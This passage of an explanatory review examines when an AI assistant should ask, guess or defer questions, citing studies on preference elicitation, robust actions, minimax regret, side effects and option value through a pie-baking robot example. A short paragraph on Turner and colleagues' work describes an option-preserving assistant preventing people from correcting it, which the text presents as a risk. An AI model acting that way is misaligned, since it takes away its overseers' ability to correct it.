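A second test used the household benchmark from *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025), which measures how well assistants discover preferences by asking. The assistant prepares meals in a text-based simulation with more than 230 objects. The user has hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food, and the score is the share of them that the result satisfies. Patel and colleagues found that existing methods asked too few questions and often failed to act on the answers.

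All the methods below used Llama-3.1-70B. The scores are for users whose preferences the assistant had seen examples of and for new users.

| Method | Preferences satisfied, familiar / new users | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 27.5% / 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.1% / 36.8% | 2.3 / 2.4 |
| Reflection-DPO, a policy fine-tuned for this task | 44.1% / 42.9% | 9.8 / 9.5 |
| Always ask | 52.1% / 50.8% | 22.2 / 22.4 |
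| REVOIR without examples | 51.5% / 49.5% | 2.0 / 2.2 |
| REVOIR with examples of other users | 58.8% / 56.0% | 2.1 / 2.0 |
| Model told the preferences | 65.5% / 65.5% | 0 |

With examples in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with about 44% for the fine-tuned policy, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did better than an assistant that asked 22 questions. The penalty for each question was equivalent to only 0.005 on a pie worth 10, which is too small to explain why REVOIR stopped at two questions.

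The results depended heavily on how the assistant represented its belief about the person's preferences. The version in the table gives each possible preference its own probability. Another version weighted complete sets of preferences, and without examples it satisfied only 33–36%, no better than ReAct. Calculating the value of a question helped little when the underlying guesses were poor.

The comparison was also uneven, because REVOIR asked all its questions before it started cooking, while the other methods could ask between actions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues regard this as a handicap for REVOIR, which makes its lead more impressive. But it also means that the household test contains no corrections and doesn't show when to ask during a task. REVOIR's one-step estimates aren't designed for mixing questions with actions that leave the task unfinished. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues list this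 as a limitation, along with looking only one step ahead and the lack of tests with real users.

### How often do people notice?

People often miss mistakes in an AI agent's work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python tasks each and a coding agent to help. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect but passed the automatic checks. The participants had the full requirements and knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed 28 of 71 defects, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

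In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the automatic checks, such as by trying an example or asking the agent to look again. But only 35 of these efforts produced evidence that could expose the defect, and in five of those cases the participant misread it. In one task, the agent had to total a member's charges, and its code left out refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed this, but testing a cancelled charge would not. When the automatic checks failed visibly, participants readily saw that something was wrong.

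If Alice noticed only 39% of wrong pies, guessing would lose about 2.6 at k = 1, well over twice the loss from asking. The 39% figure doesn't carry over directly to other tasks, because the experimenters planted the defects to be hard to see, and detection ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The defects also broke written requirements, so a question about the user's preferences might not have prevented them. Still, the experiment shows that a lack of complaints is poor evidence that an assistant guessed correctly.

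*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that watching an agent work can catch mistakes early but often demands more than people can keep up with. In interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that their understanding of agents was mostly limited to what they could directly observe, such as outputs and changes.

An assistant could make its guesses easier to see. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, tested a side panel called Sidecar. While an agent works, the panel lists decisions the agent has made that the user never specified, such as a layout or a formula, with the evidence for each. The agent keeps working whether or not the user reads the list.

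Before building the panel, Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 people who used agents every day. Ten said they often watched for errors or wrong assumptions, and one had stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. But most found the agents' running notes hard to follow. In a later experiment, 16 people made short videos or simple web applications, once with the panel and once without it. Six found unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One participant saw what kind of game the agent was building and stepped in. Without the panel, the same person understood what the agent was doing only when the finished interface appeared.

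An early warning can raise the chance that someone notices a mistake and reduce the work of fixing it. Suppose the robot leaves a note on the counter that reads "making apple". Reading it adds a loss of 0.2 for Alice and raises the share of wrong pies she notices from 80% to 95%. At k = 1, the expected loss is 0.2 + 0.4 × (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10) = 0.78, which is lower than the loss from asking. If she sees the note before the pie goes into the oven, k also falls.

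Pu and colleagues didn't measure what share of mistakes people caught with or without the panel, so the experiment can't show how large these effects are in practice. With the panel, participants' median rating of mental demand also rose from 2.5 to 5 on a seven-point scale, though some of the increase may have come from learning a new tool in a short session. One designer wanted notices about spacing and fonts rather than about an algorithm. Reading a list of every decision could become as tiring as answering a series of questions.

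### Mistakes that no one can undo

Some corrections come too late to prevent harm. In the version of the pie task where apples might make Alice ill, she would discover the mistake by eating the pie. Her complaint might improve the next pie, but it would not undo the harm from this one.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied an assistant that makes a long series of T decisions, any of which could do irreparable harm. At each step, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole series is the product of the chances at each step, μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T. A 0.1% risk per step leaves a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps, so a low average error rate isn't enough to make a long series safe.

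Plaut and colleagues measured performance by regret, which here is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the assistant's. They wanted both regret and the share of steps on which the assistant asks to approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows.

They proved that no method can guarantee this in general. If the assistant asks ever more rarely, then in some environments it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, each with its own right action, so a question in one region reveals nothing about the others. In most regions the assistant never asks, so it has to guess. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but over many steps these risks add up until a catastrophe is almost certain.

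A guarantee becomes possible under these assumptions:

- A mentor is always available. The mentor may be imperfect, but the guarantee is only that the assistant will be nearly as safe as the mentor.
- The mentor's choice in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. Formally, if π(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then |μₜ(x, π(x)) − μₜ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for some constant L, where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two situations.
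- The mentor's way of choosing belongs to a known set of policies that is simple enough to learn in settings without catastrophes. (The exact condition is finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension if the situations are also spread out enough. Both dimensions measure how complicated the set is.)

The assistant does not need to see the risks μₜ, even afterwards. It keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor. It occasionally asks at random to keep learning. It also asks whenever it is about to take an action that the mentor has not shown it in a similar enough situation.

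The theorem sets upper limits on both quantities. Leaving out constants and logarithms, regret shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows no faster than T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of measurements that describe a situation. Over a million steps, the formula for questions gives 100,000 with one measurement, or one question every ten steps, and about 720,000 with ten measurements. An assistant might need fewer questions in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will soon work alone.

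A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning high reward. In its example, an assistant must choose between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. If the assistant can only experiment, it has no safe way to find out which is which. With a mentor and similar assumptions, an assistant using the paper's method earns nearly as much reward per step as the mentor in the long run, and it again asks less often over time.

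Asking in unfamiliar situations can also protect against dangers missing from the assistant's list of guesses. REVOIR would take an allergy into account only if the model's guesses included allergies. An assistant following Plaut and colleagues' rule would ask because it had never cooked for a guest like this one, if its description of the situation included whatever made the guest different. But it would also ask about many new guests who could eat anything.

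## What can an assistant usefully do before it has the answer?

The robot can make the crust before it knows which pie Alice wants, because both pies need the same one. Making the crust is a reward-robust action, one that belongs to a best plan under every candidate reward.

### A test for reward-robust actions

For a candidate reward θ, let Q_θ(s, a) be the total reward from taking action a in state s and then doing whatever is best under θ for the rest of the episode. Let V_θ(s) be the highest of these values over all the actions available in s. The action a is reward-robust in s if

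Q_θ(s, a) = V_θ(s) for every candidate θ.

A weaker version allows a small loss, ε, under each candidate:

V_θ(s) − Q_θ(s, a) ≤ ε for every candidate θ.

To apply either test, the assistant solves the task once for each candidate, as if it knew that candidate was the true one. It puts the resulting values in a table with a row for each action and a column for each candidate. The loss for each cell is how far its value falls below the highest value in the same column for that step.

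| Action | If Alice wants apple | If Alice wants cherry | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: make the crust | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Step 1: do nothing | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Step 1: call the office | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Step 2: add apple | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Step 2: add cherry | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Step 2: do nothing | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Step 2: ask Alice | 9 | 9 | 1 |

Making the crust is the only action here that passes the strict test. No action in step 2 passes it, because the choice of filling is reward-dependent, meaning that the best filling differs between the candidates.

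Because the test doesn't use the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, a robot that was wrongly 95% sure the person wanted apple would still find that the crust is robust. Calibration errors that can lead to a bad decision about whether to ask therefore don't affect this part of its plan.

The weaker test allows a loss of up to ε at every step, so the losses can add up to nε over n steps. With ε = 1, doing nothing passes in both steps, and a robot that kept choosing it would lose 1 each time, so ten idle steps would be as bad as the wrong pie. A designer who wants to limit the total loss for a task has to divide that limit among its steps.

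Each value in the table is also based on the assumption that the robot will know Alice's wish from the next step onwards. After making the crust, the robot can still make a pie worth 10, but it has to find out which filling to add.

### Four plans for the pie

With the penalties from the pie task, the robot's four main plans compare as follows.

| Plan | Expected value of the pie | Question | Delay | Total |
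|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the crust and add apple without asking | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Call Alice at work, then bake | 10 | −3 | 0 | 7 |
| Do nothing until she is home, ask, then bake | 10 | −1 | −1 | 8 |
| Make the crust, ask when she is home, add the filling | 10 | −1 | 0 | 9 |

No plan can earn more than 9, because the robot earns at most 6 without asking, and asking any question takes at least 1 off the 10 it can earn for a pie.

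The best plan earns 2 more than calling the office. The robot makes the crust in step 1 under both plans, so the whole difference comes from the best plan's question subtracting less. The best plan also earns 1 more than doing nothing until Alice is home, because the robot makes the crust while it waits. If calling the office also subtracted only 1, calling would earn 9 too, and the robot would gain nothing by making the crust before asking.

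The work lets the robot wait to ask the question with the smaller penalty without losing time. If each step of delay subtracted 3 from the robot's score, a robot that waited idly would score 6, which is less than it would score by calling the office. A robot that made the crust while it waited would still score 9.

### Finding the steps that good plans share

With two candidates, the robot can simply compare two plans. But the possible rewards may form a continuous range, for example if Alice could value an apple pie at anything from 0 to 10. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, deal with this by listing every policy that is best for at least one possible reward. They call these policies nondominated. Their algorithm builds the list as follows:

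1. Choose any possible reward, find the best policy for it and put that policy on the list.
2. Take a policy from the list and consider changing what it does first in one state.
3. Search for a possible reward under which the changed policy would beat everything on the list.
4. If there is one, add the best policy for that reward. Stop when no change to any listed policy leads to such a reward.

Regan and Boutilier use the list to limit an assistant's worst possible loss, but it can also be used to find robust actions. An action is robust in a given state if every policy on the complete list takes it there. In the pie task, the list has one policy for apple and one for cherry, and both begin with the crust.

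*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, by Oh and Kim (2011), presents the same idea geometrically. The space of possible rewards is divided into regions, each with its own best policy. Oh and Kim's algorithm finds the boundaries of one region, crosses them into the neighbouring regions and repeats. In their experiments it was orders of magnitude faster than Regan and Boutilier's method. An action is robust if it is part of the best policy in every region.

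The list can become very long. Regan and Boutilier generated random problems with 64 states and varied how many numbers it took to describe the reward.

| Numbers describing the reward | Average policies on the list | Average time to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

The size of the world mattered much less. In a separate test with a simple reward, going from 4 states to 64 raised the average number of policies only from 3.5 to 11.3. A robot may therefore have a harder problem in a small kitchen where Alice cares about eight things at once than in a large kitchen where she cares only about the filling.

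A partial list of policies is often good enough for estimating the worst possible loss. In problems with 256 states and six reward numbers, 500 policies brought the estimate to within 2% of the true value. But a partial list can't prove that an action is robust, because a missing policy might choose a different action. The person's answers help because each one rules out some rewards and may remove policies that were best only for those rewards. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier prune the list and add to it as the answers come in.

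### Limiting the worst loss

When no action is robust, an assistant can look for the policy with the smallest worst-case loss. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, define the regret of a policy π under a reward θ as the best achievable value minus the value of π. Its maximum regret is

MR(π) = max_θ [V_θ − V_θ^π],

where V_θ is the best achievable value from the start of the task and V_θ^π is what π achieves. A minimax-regret policy makes this maximum as small as possible. If its maximum regret is δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ on average, whichever possible reward is the true one.

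Suppose the robot can't reach Alice, but she would also accept a fruit crumble, worth 8 to her whatever the fruit. Adding apple to the pie has a maximum regret of 10, and so does adding cherry. Tossing a coin to choose the filling lowers the maximum expected regret to 5. The crumble has a regret of only 2 whichever filling she wants, so it is the minimax-regret choice.

The crumble is still not robust, because under each candidate some pie would be better. A robust action must lose nothing under any candidate, whereas a minimax-regret policy only needs a worst loss no greater than any alternative's, and that loss can be well above zero. If the maximum regret is zero, the policy is best under every candidate and all the actions it leads to are robust.

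A robust step can also narrow later choices. The crumble needs a topping instead of a crust, so once the robot has made the crust, it can no longer make the crumble. This doesn't matter if Alice will be home to answer a question, because the pie then earns 9. But if she can't be reached, a robot that has made the crust has to guess, for an expected 6, when it could have had 8 from the crumble. A robust action is therefore a good first step if the answer will arrive in time, but it may be a poor one otherwise.

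Minimax regret is less cautious than the older maximin rule, which picks the policy with the highest worst-case value. Suppose Alice may have a cold. A pie is worth 10 to her if she is well and 1 if she has a cold, while soup is worth 4 and 2. Maximin picks the soup, because its worst value is 2 and the pie's is 1. Minimax regret picks the pie, because it falls short of the best choice by at most 1, while the soup can fall short by 6. Neither rule uses probabilities, so both can give a very unlikely possibility too much influence.

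Regan and Boutilier also used regret to choose questions. In one experiment, they generated 20 random problems, each with 50 unknown rewards, and simulated a person who truthfully answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reward was at least 5. They asked about rewards that still had a wide range of possible values and mattered most to either the current policy or the rival policy that could outperform it by the largest margin.

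Maximum regret fell to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, even though about two thirds of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained. By then, the policy was best under every reward still possible, so the assistant could complete the task without learning the rest. Another method, which always asked about the reward with the widest range of possible values, left less than a sixth of the uncertainty but reduced regret more slowly.

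### Side effects that need a question

An assistant often knows its main goal but is unsure what it may disturb along the way. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh sort the features of the world into free, locked and unknown. A robot may change free features, such as its own position, but not locked ones, such as a priceless vase. It treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise.

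In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. It doesn't know whether it may dirty a carpet, move any of three boxes or open either of two closed doors. The fastest route crosses the carpet. The next two fastest go through an open doorway, each moving a different box, and then open a door near the switch. A slower route goes around all the boxes but needs the same door. Whatever the robot is allowed to do, its best route never involves the third box or the other closed door, so it has no reason to ask about them.

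To find the features worth asking about, the robot first plans as if every unknown feature were free to change and notes which ones the plan would change. It then locks some of those features, plans again and notes any others the new plan would change. It continues until it has covered every combination of the noted features, skipping those where it can tell that an earlier plan would still be best. In the example, it finds four relevant features and can skip 11 of their 16 combinations.

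The robot could also use this procedure to find work to do between questions. If the user rules out the carpet but allows the door, the three remaining routes all begin at the open doorway, so the robot could go there before asking about the boxes. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, though, the robot could ask only one question, about a limited number of features, and had to ask it before moving.

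The robot chose that question by minimax regret, comparing it with the best question it could have asked under each possible set of permissions. In one variation, the user might let the robot open a door only if it closed the door afterwards. Using a simpler method, which builds the question around the most promising route, the robot asked whether it could open the door and whether it could leave it open. Using minimax regret, it asked about opening the door and crossing the carpet. Permission to cross the carpet was worth more than permission to leave the door open, because closing the door takes only one extra step.

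Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials on a small grid with ten randomly placed carpets. Their method had its largest advantage over the simpler one when all ten carpets were relevant and the robot could ask about four of them. When the robot could ask about nearly all the carpets, it hardly mattered which ones it chose.

Sometimes a robot starts without a route it knows is permitted. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) choose questions so that the robot needs as few as possible, on average, to find a permitted route or prove that none exists. In a small example, two routes share one obstacle, and each also has its own. The probability that the user will let the robot disturb an obstacle is 0.5 for the shared one and 0.6 for each of the others. Asking about the shared obstacle first takes 1.7 questions on average, because a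 refusal rules out both routes. Asking about the likelier permissions first takes 2.24.

Both routes disturb the shared obstacle, but disturbing it isn't a robust action, because the user may care about the obstacle. In that case, the best choice is to leave it alone and report that the task can't be done. An assistant therefore can't identify robust actions just by finding the steps that all routes to its goal share. It also has to check whether the user might prefer that it take none of those routes.

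A robot that treats every unknown feature as locked protects people from unwelcome changes, but it guards against scuffing a carpet as strictly as against breaking an heirloom. It won't cross the carpet without permission even if it is 99% sure that nobody minds. If it weighed the value of an answer against the burden of asking, it would avoid many of these questions but occasionally cause an unwanted side effect.

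### When the list of candidates is wrong or too long

An action is robust only relative to the candidates on the list. Suppose Alice might be unable to eat wheat, and the robot makes an ordinary crust. If she can't eat it and the robot has plenty of both wheat and wheat-free flour, it can throw the crust away and start again, losing 1 for the delay. If the crust used up the butter, she gets no pie and the robot loses 10. The original table has no column for Alice being unable to eat wheat, so the crust's largest loss is listed as 0 in both cases.

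The assistant's model of the world can have the same gap. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) describes a robot that may dirty a rug by pushing a box over it, because the robot's model doesn't include this side effect. Zhang and colleagues also assume that someone has given the robot a list of features that the user understands. Their method can determine that the robot doesn't need to ask about the rug, but only if the rug is on the list.

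Adding candidates makes the list more likely to include what the person wants, but leaves fewer robust actions. If the robot adds the possibility that Alice wants no dessert, making any crust could waste ingredients. In Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft task, an assistant is unlikely to find a block that belongs in every possible structure. An assistant could settle for an action with a small loss under candidates that together have, say, 95% of the probability. It would still risk a loss under the other 5%, and that risk could be large if one of those candidates involves an allergy.

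An assistant can also prepare for goals that have no step in common. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) study an assistant that learns its true goal only later, like a driver waiting for a passenger or a restaurant waiting for an order. If it has a fixed chance p of learning the goal at each step, its best behaviour until then is to maximize, over time, a reward of

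(1 − p) · E[R(s)] + p · E[V_R(s)]

for each state s it visits, where R(s) is the immediate reward and V_R(s) is the most it could earn from s once it knew the goal. Both are averages over the possible goals, and the discount factor is also multiplied by 1 − p. A driver might therefore wait in the town centre even if no passenger's best route starts there. Robust work advances a best plan for every candidate, whereas an action taken only to keep options open may belong to none of those plans.

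Keeping options open can also conflict with accepting help. Turner and colleagues warn that an assistant that shares its surroundings with people might prevent them from correcting it to protect its ability to pursue its present goal. It might also wander too far away for them to reach easily.

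## When should a question wait until it matters?

The robot can make the crust first and ask about the filling later without losing any time. But if Alice is home all day and a question carries a penalty of 1 whenever the robot asks it, waiting helps only if the robot might learn something in the meantime.

Suppose nobody has checked the pantry, and there is a 0.3 chance that it holds only one kind of fruit. The robot will find out when it fetches the filling. If there is only one kind, the robot can make only one kind of pie, so it has nothing to ask.

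### The deferral rule

The choice between asking now and asking later depends on four quantities:

- q is the chance that the question becomes irrelevant before the assistant needs the answer.
- c_now is the cost of asking now.
- c_later is the cost of asking when the answer is needed.
- d is the expected loss from proceeding without the answer until then.

(Earlier, q stood for a question and d for the gap between a right and a wrong choice.)

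Assume that the question is worth asking whenever it still matters. Let V be the expected reward of an assistant that has the answer from the start, before subtracting the cost of asking. Asking now earns V − c_now. An assistant that defers pays c_later only if the question still matters, so it earns V − (1 − q) × c_later − d. V appears in both, so the assistant should defer when

(1 − q) × c_later + d < c_now.

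In the pantry example, both costs are 1, and the robot loses nothing by making the crust first. Deferring costs 0.7 × 1 + 0 = 0.7 on average, and asking now costs 1, so the robot should wait.

Now suppose that apple pies need a thick crust and cherry pies a thin one. A robot that doesn't know the filling makes a medium crust, which lowers the pie's value by 0.5. Deferring then costs 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2, so the robot should ask now. When both costs equal c, the rule is to defer if q × c is greater than d. Here the robot saves 0.3 on questions by waiting, so it should wait only if the medium crust lowers the pie's value by less than 0.3.

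For the original pie task, where q is 0, the rule gives the same totals as before.

An assistant has to estimate q and may get it wrong. A wrong estimate does no harm if d is 0 and a later question is no more burdensome than an early one, because waiting is then at least as good as asking early for any value of q. When early work carries a loss, overestimating q can lead the assistant to wait when it should ask.

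### What an assistant gains by waiting

A question can wait if it concerns a situation that may never come up. For example, a coding agent needs to know what to do with duplicate records only if the file has any.

An assistant may also come across the answer while it works. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) warn in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* that an agent that asks too early may ask about something it could have inferred from material it would see later, while one that asks too late may already have taken irreversible steps.

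Even partial evidence can make a question unnecessary. Suppose the robot can look in the fridge from the earlier example before it asks. With probability 0.54 it finds fresh cherries, which leave it only two thirds sure of cherry, so it asks, for a loss of 1. With probability 0.46 it finds none and becomes 91% sure of apple, just past the 90% threshold for acting, so it adds apple, for an expected loss of 0.87. Looking first therefore gives an average loss of 0.94, compared with 1 for asking straight away. The gain is small because the robot still makes the wrong pie about 9% of the time when it skips the question. To cover cases like this, the rule should use the smaller of the loss from asking and the expected loss from guessing in place of c_later.

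A later question can also be more specific. If the robot asks before it opens the pantry, Alice might say "blueberry", and it would have to ask again if there were no blueberries. After looking inside, it can ask her to choose from the fruit that is there. If one early question in five led to a second, asking early would take an average of 1.2 questions instead of 1.

### What it can lose

The loss d includes any damage the assistant can't repair and any work it has to redo once it hears the answer. In the version of the task with a 5% chance that apples make Alice ill, making the apple pie without asking loses 5 on average, while asking loses only 1. If the robot would make the pie before its later chance to ask, it shouldn't defer the question.

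Alice might also go out before the robot needs her answer. Let r be the chance that she has left by then. If she has, and both fruits are in the pantry, the robot has to guess, which loses 4 on average. With both costs at 1 and no loss on the crust, deferring costs

0.7 × [(1 − r) × 1 + r × 4] = 0.7 × (1 + 3r).

This is less than 1 only if r is below 1/7, so a one-in-five chance that Alice leaves is enough reason to ask her now, even though the question might be unnecessary.

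The robot can ask several questions in one interruption. Suppose 80% of the burden of a question comes from breaking Alice's concentration and 20% from answering it. The robot has two questions for her, and each has an independent 30% chance of becoming irrelevant.

| Plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Ask both now, together | 0.8 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.20 |
| Defer each to a separate moment | 2 × 0.7 × 1 = 1.40 |
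| Defer both, then ask whatever remains together | 0.91 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.7 × 0.2 ≈ 1.01 |

Considered separately, each question should wait. But if the robot would need the two answers at different times, it does better to ask both now. An assistant that applies the rule to one question at a time will wrongly defer both.

### The value of waiting in economics

Economists have studied a similar decision about investments that are hard to reverse. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, applied it to natural land. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out a simple version with two periods. In each period, someone decides whether to preserve a piece of land or develop it. Nobody can reverse the development, and the future benefits of each choice become known only at the start of the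 second period. Preserving the land at first allows a better-informed choice later, and the gain from this is

E[max] − max E,

the average of the best outcomes minus the best of the average outcomes. The value of information has the same form.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a parallel theory for business investment in a 1994 book. Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50 with equal probability and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $300 after costs, so the usual advice would be to build. But waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so the flexibility to wait is worth $86. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because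 the revenue lost by waiting would outweigh the benefit of avoiding a bad investment.

Fisher argued that the two theories measure the same thing. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the value of learning, given that one waits, from the net value of waiting. In Pindyck's example, if the firm waited a year and then built whatever the price, the investment would be worth $273, which is $27 less than if it built now. Learning the price before deciding adds $114, so the net gain is again $86, allowing for rounding. An assistant should also subtract the loss from delay from the value of what it would learn by waiting.

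Waiting is useful only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime. The OECD lists the opportunity to learn as a necessary element, along with uncertainty and irreversibility. Pindyck's firm learns the price by waiting a year, but Alice's robot could wait all day without learning which filling she wants. It has to ask at some point, unless other evidence shows which one she wants.

Asking the question is the closest parallel to building the factory, because the robot can't give Alice her time back once it has interrupted her. By waiting, it keeps the option not to interrupt her, just as the firm keeps the option not to build. In the pantry example, this option is worth 0.3. Pindyck also notes that a firm has less reason to wait when a patent or a mineral lease is about to expire. Similarly, an assistant has less reason to wait when the person is about to leave.

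### Planning a series of questions

Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, treats finding out someone's preferences as a sequence of decisions. At each point the system can ask a question, which has a cost, or make a final decision for the user. The hidden state is the user's utility function, which gives each outcome a value from 0 to 1. The value of a belief b is the better of two options:

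V(b) = max { max_a E[U(a) | b], max_x [ −c(x) + γ Σ_y P(y | x, b) V(b_y) ] }.

The first option is to make the best decision a now. The second is to ask the best question x, hear an answer y and continue from the updated belief b_y. Because V appears on both sides of the equation, the value of a question includes the value of any useful questions that might follow it.

This avoids the problem with the sauce and the spice, where a robot that looked only one question ahead asked nothing. In Boutilier's example, the system has a safe choice worth about 0.75. No single answer would make it give up that choice, but two or three accurate answers raise the value to about 0.95, with a penalty of 0.02 per question.

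Boutilier did most of the computation in advance. For a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, this took about 3.3 hours on a computer of the time. The system could then choose each question in a few hundredths of a second. The approximations were rough, and the system often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

The model leaves out questions about outcomes that can't happen, since the values of those outcomes can't affect the decision. But every decision ends the process, so the assistant can't do part of the task, such as making the crust or opening the pantry, between questions. Allowing it to do so would make this the kind of assistance problem described at the start, in which a question can become more or less burdensome or useful as the task goes on.

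### The latest safe moment

The latest safe moment for a question is the last point at which the assistant can still get the answer in time to follow the best plan for every candidate reward. An assistant can find it in two steps:

1. Follow reward-robust actions forward from the present until none is available. That step is the first reward-dependent choice.
2. Work backwards from that choice, allowing time for the answer to arrive and leaving out any moment when the person can't be reached.

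The first reward-dependent choice can come earlier than it seems. If the cherries need an hour to thaw, the robot has to decide at least an hour before it fills the pie whether to take them out of the freezer. Questions can also have different deadlines. If Alice might be unable to eat wheat, the robot needs to ask about that before it makes the crust, but its question about the filling can wait.

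The latest safe moment isn't always the best one. To choose among the moments up to the deadline, the assistant can apply the deferral rule repeatedly, starting at the end. Let W_t be the lowest expected cost from step t onwards, if the question still matters. Then

W_t = min { c_t, (1 − q_t) × W_(t+1) + d_t },

where c_t is the cost of asking just before step t, q_t is the chance that the question becomes irrelevant during that step, and d_t is the loss from taking the step without the answer. At the final choice, not asking means guessing.

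Suppose the pie takes four steps and Alice is busier at some times than others. There is again a 0.3 chance that the pantry holds only one fruit. The calculation runs down the table.

| Before which step? | What Alice is doing | Cost of asking | Cost of not asking yet | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4: add the filling | Talking on the phone | 2 | 4 (guess) | Ask, 2 |
| 3: open the pantry | Reading | 1 | 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 | Ask, 1 |
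| 2: line the tin | Unpacking shopping | 1.5 | 1 | Wait, 1 |
| 1: make the crust | Working at the office | 3 | 1 | Wait, 1 |

The robot could safely wait until just before step 4 to ask, but it should ask before step 3, while Alice is reading, to avoid interrupting her phone call. Asking this early carries a 0.3 chance that the question is unnecessary. If the penalty for asking before step 4 were only 1, the expected penalty for waiting until then would be 0.7, and the robot should check the pantry first.

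### Leaving parts of a plan open

In the 1970s, AI planning researchers began building programs that put off decisions. In this approach, called least-commitment planning, the program records only the choices that the plan needs so far. If two steps can happen in either order, the program leaves their order open. It can also use a variable in place of a detail, as in "add X to the pie", and narrow down X later.

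For Alice's pie, such a planner would require the robot to make the crust and ask Alice, in either order, before adding the filling. The planner also tracks what each step depends on. Asking requires Alice to be home, so the planner would place the question before she goes out. The robot can then choose when to ask within that window by weighing the drawbacks of different times.

These planners usually know the goal and put off choices to make the search for a plan easier. Many researchers came to see this as the most efficient strategy, but Veloso and Stone found evidence in *FLECS* that committing early can work better when the hard part is choosing which action to use. A planner that settles some steps early can simulate their effects and use the resulting state to make its next choice. The FLECS planner can switch between early and delayed commitment within a single problem.

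The same method can help an assistant find out sooner what it needs to ask. The robot could assume for now that Alice wants apple, simulate the rest of the recipe and discover that an apple pie would need the oven for longer than the evening allows. It could then raise the problem with her before starting. If the assumption is wrong, the robot loses only some computing time, because it can undo the choice in a simulation but not after putting the apples in the crust.

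### Misunderstandings that go unseen

An assistant that habitually defers its questions may leave the person unaware of what it has misunderstood. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) points out that a robot's questions also show people what it has learned and what still confuses it. In one example, a robot knows that it should stack the dishes but is unsure how high to carry them. It can ask about the height in a way that also makes clear that it plans to stack them. An online survey confirmed that questions chosen this way conveyed what the robot had learned.

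The deferral rule doesn't count this benefit, because the assistant calculates q and d from the candidates it already has in mind. Suppose there is a 5% chance that Alice wants a savoury pie, which the robot hasn't considered. If it asks "apple or cherry?" before starting, she will correct it. If it waits, the mistake wastes 6 in ingredients and time. The expected loss from waiting is 0.05 × 6 = 0.3, which cancels everything the robot saved by waiting to check the pantry.

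One could reply that the assistant can state its assumption without asking. The robot could leave a note, as it did when it guessed apple, this time saying that it is making a sweet crust and will ask about the filling later. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (2018) describes a physical version of this, in which a robot shows a person its current best estimate of the right path and the person corrects it, for example by pushing the robot's arm farther from a laptop. The paper also points out that a single best path doesn't show how unsure the robot is. A note should therefore make clear which details are settled and which are still open.

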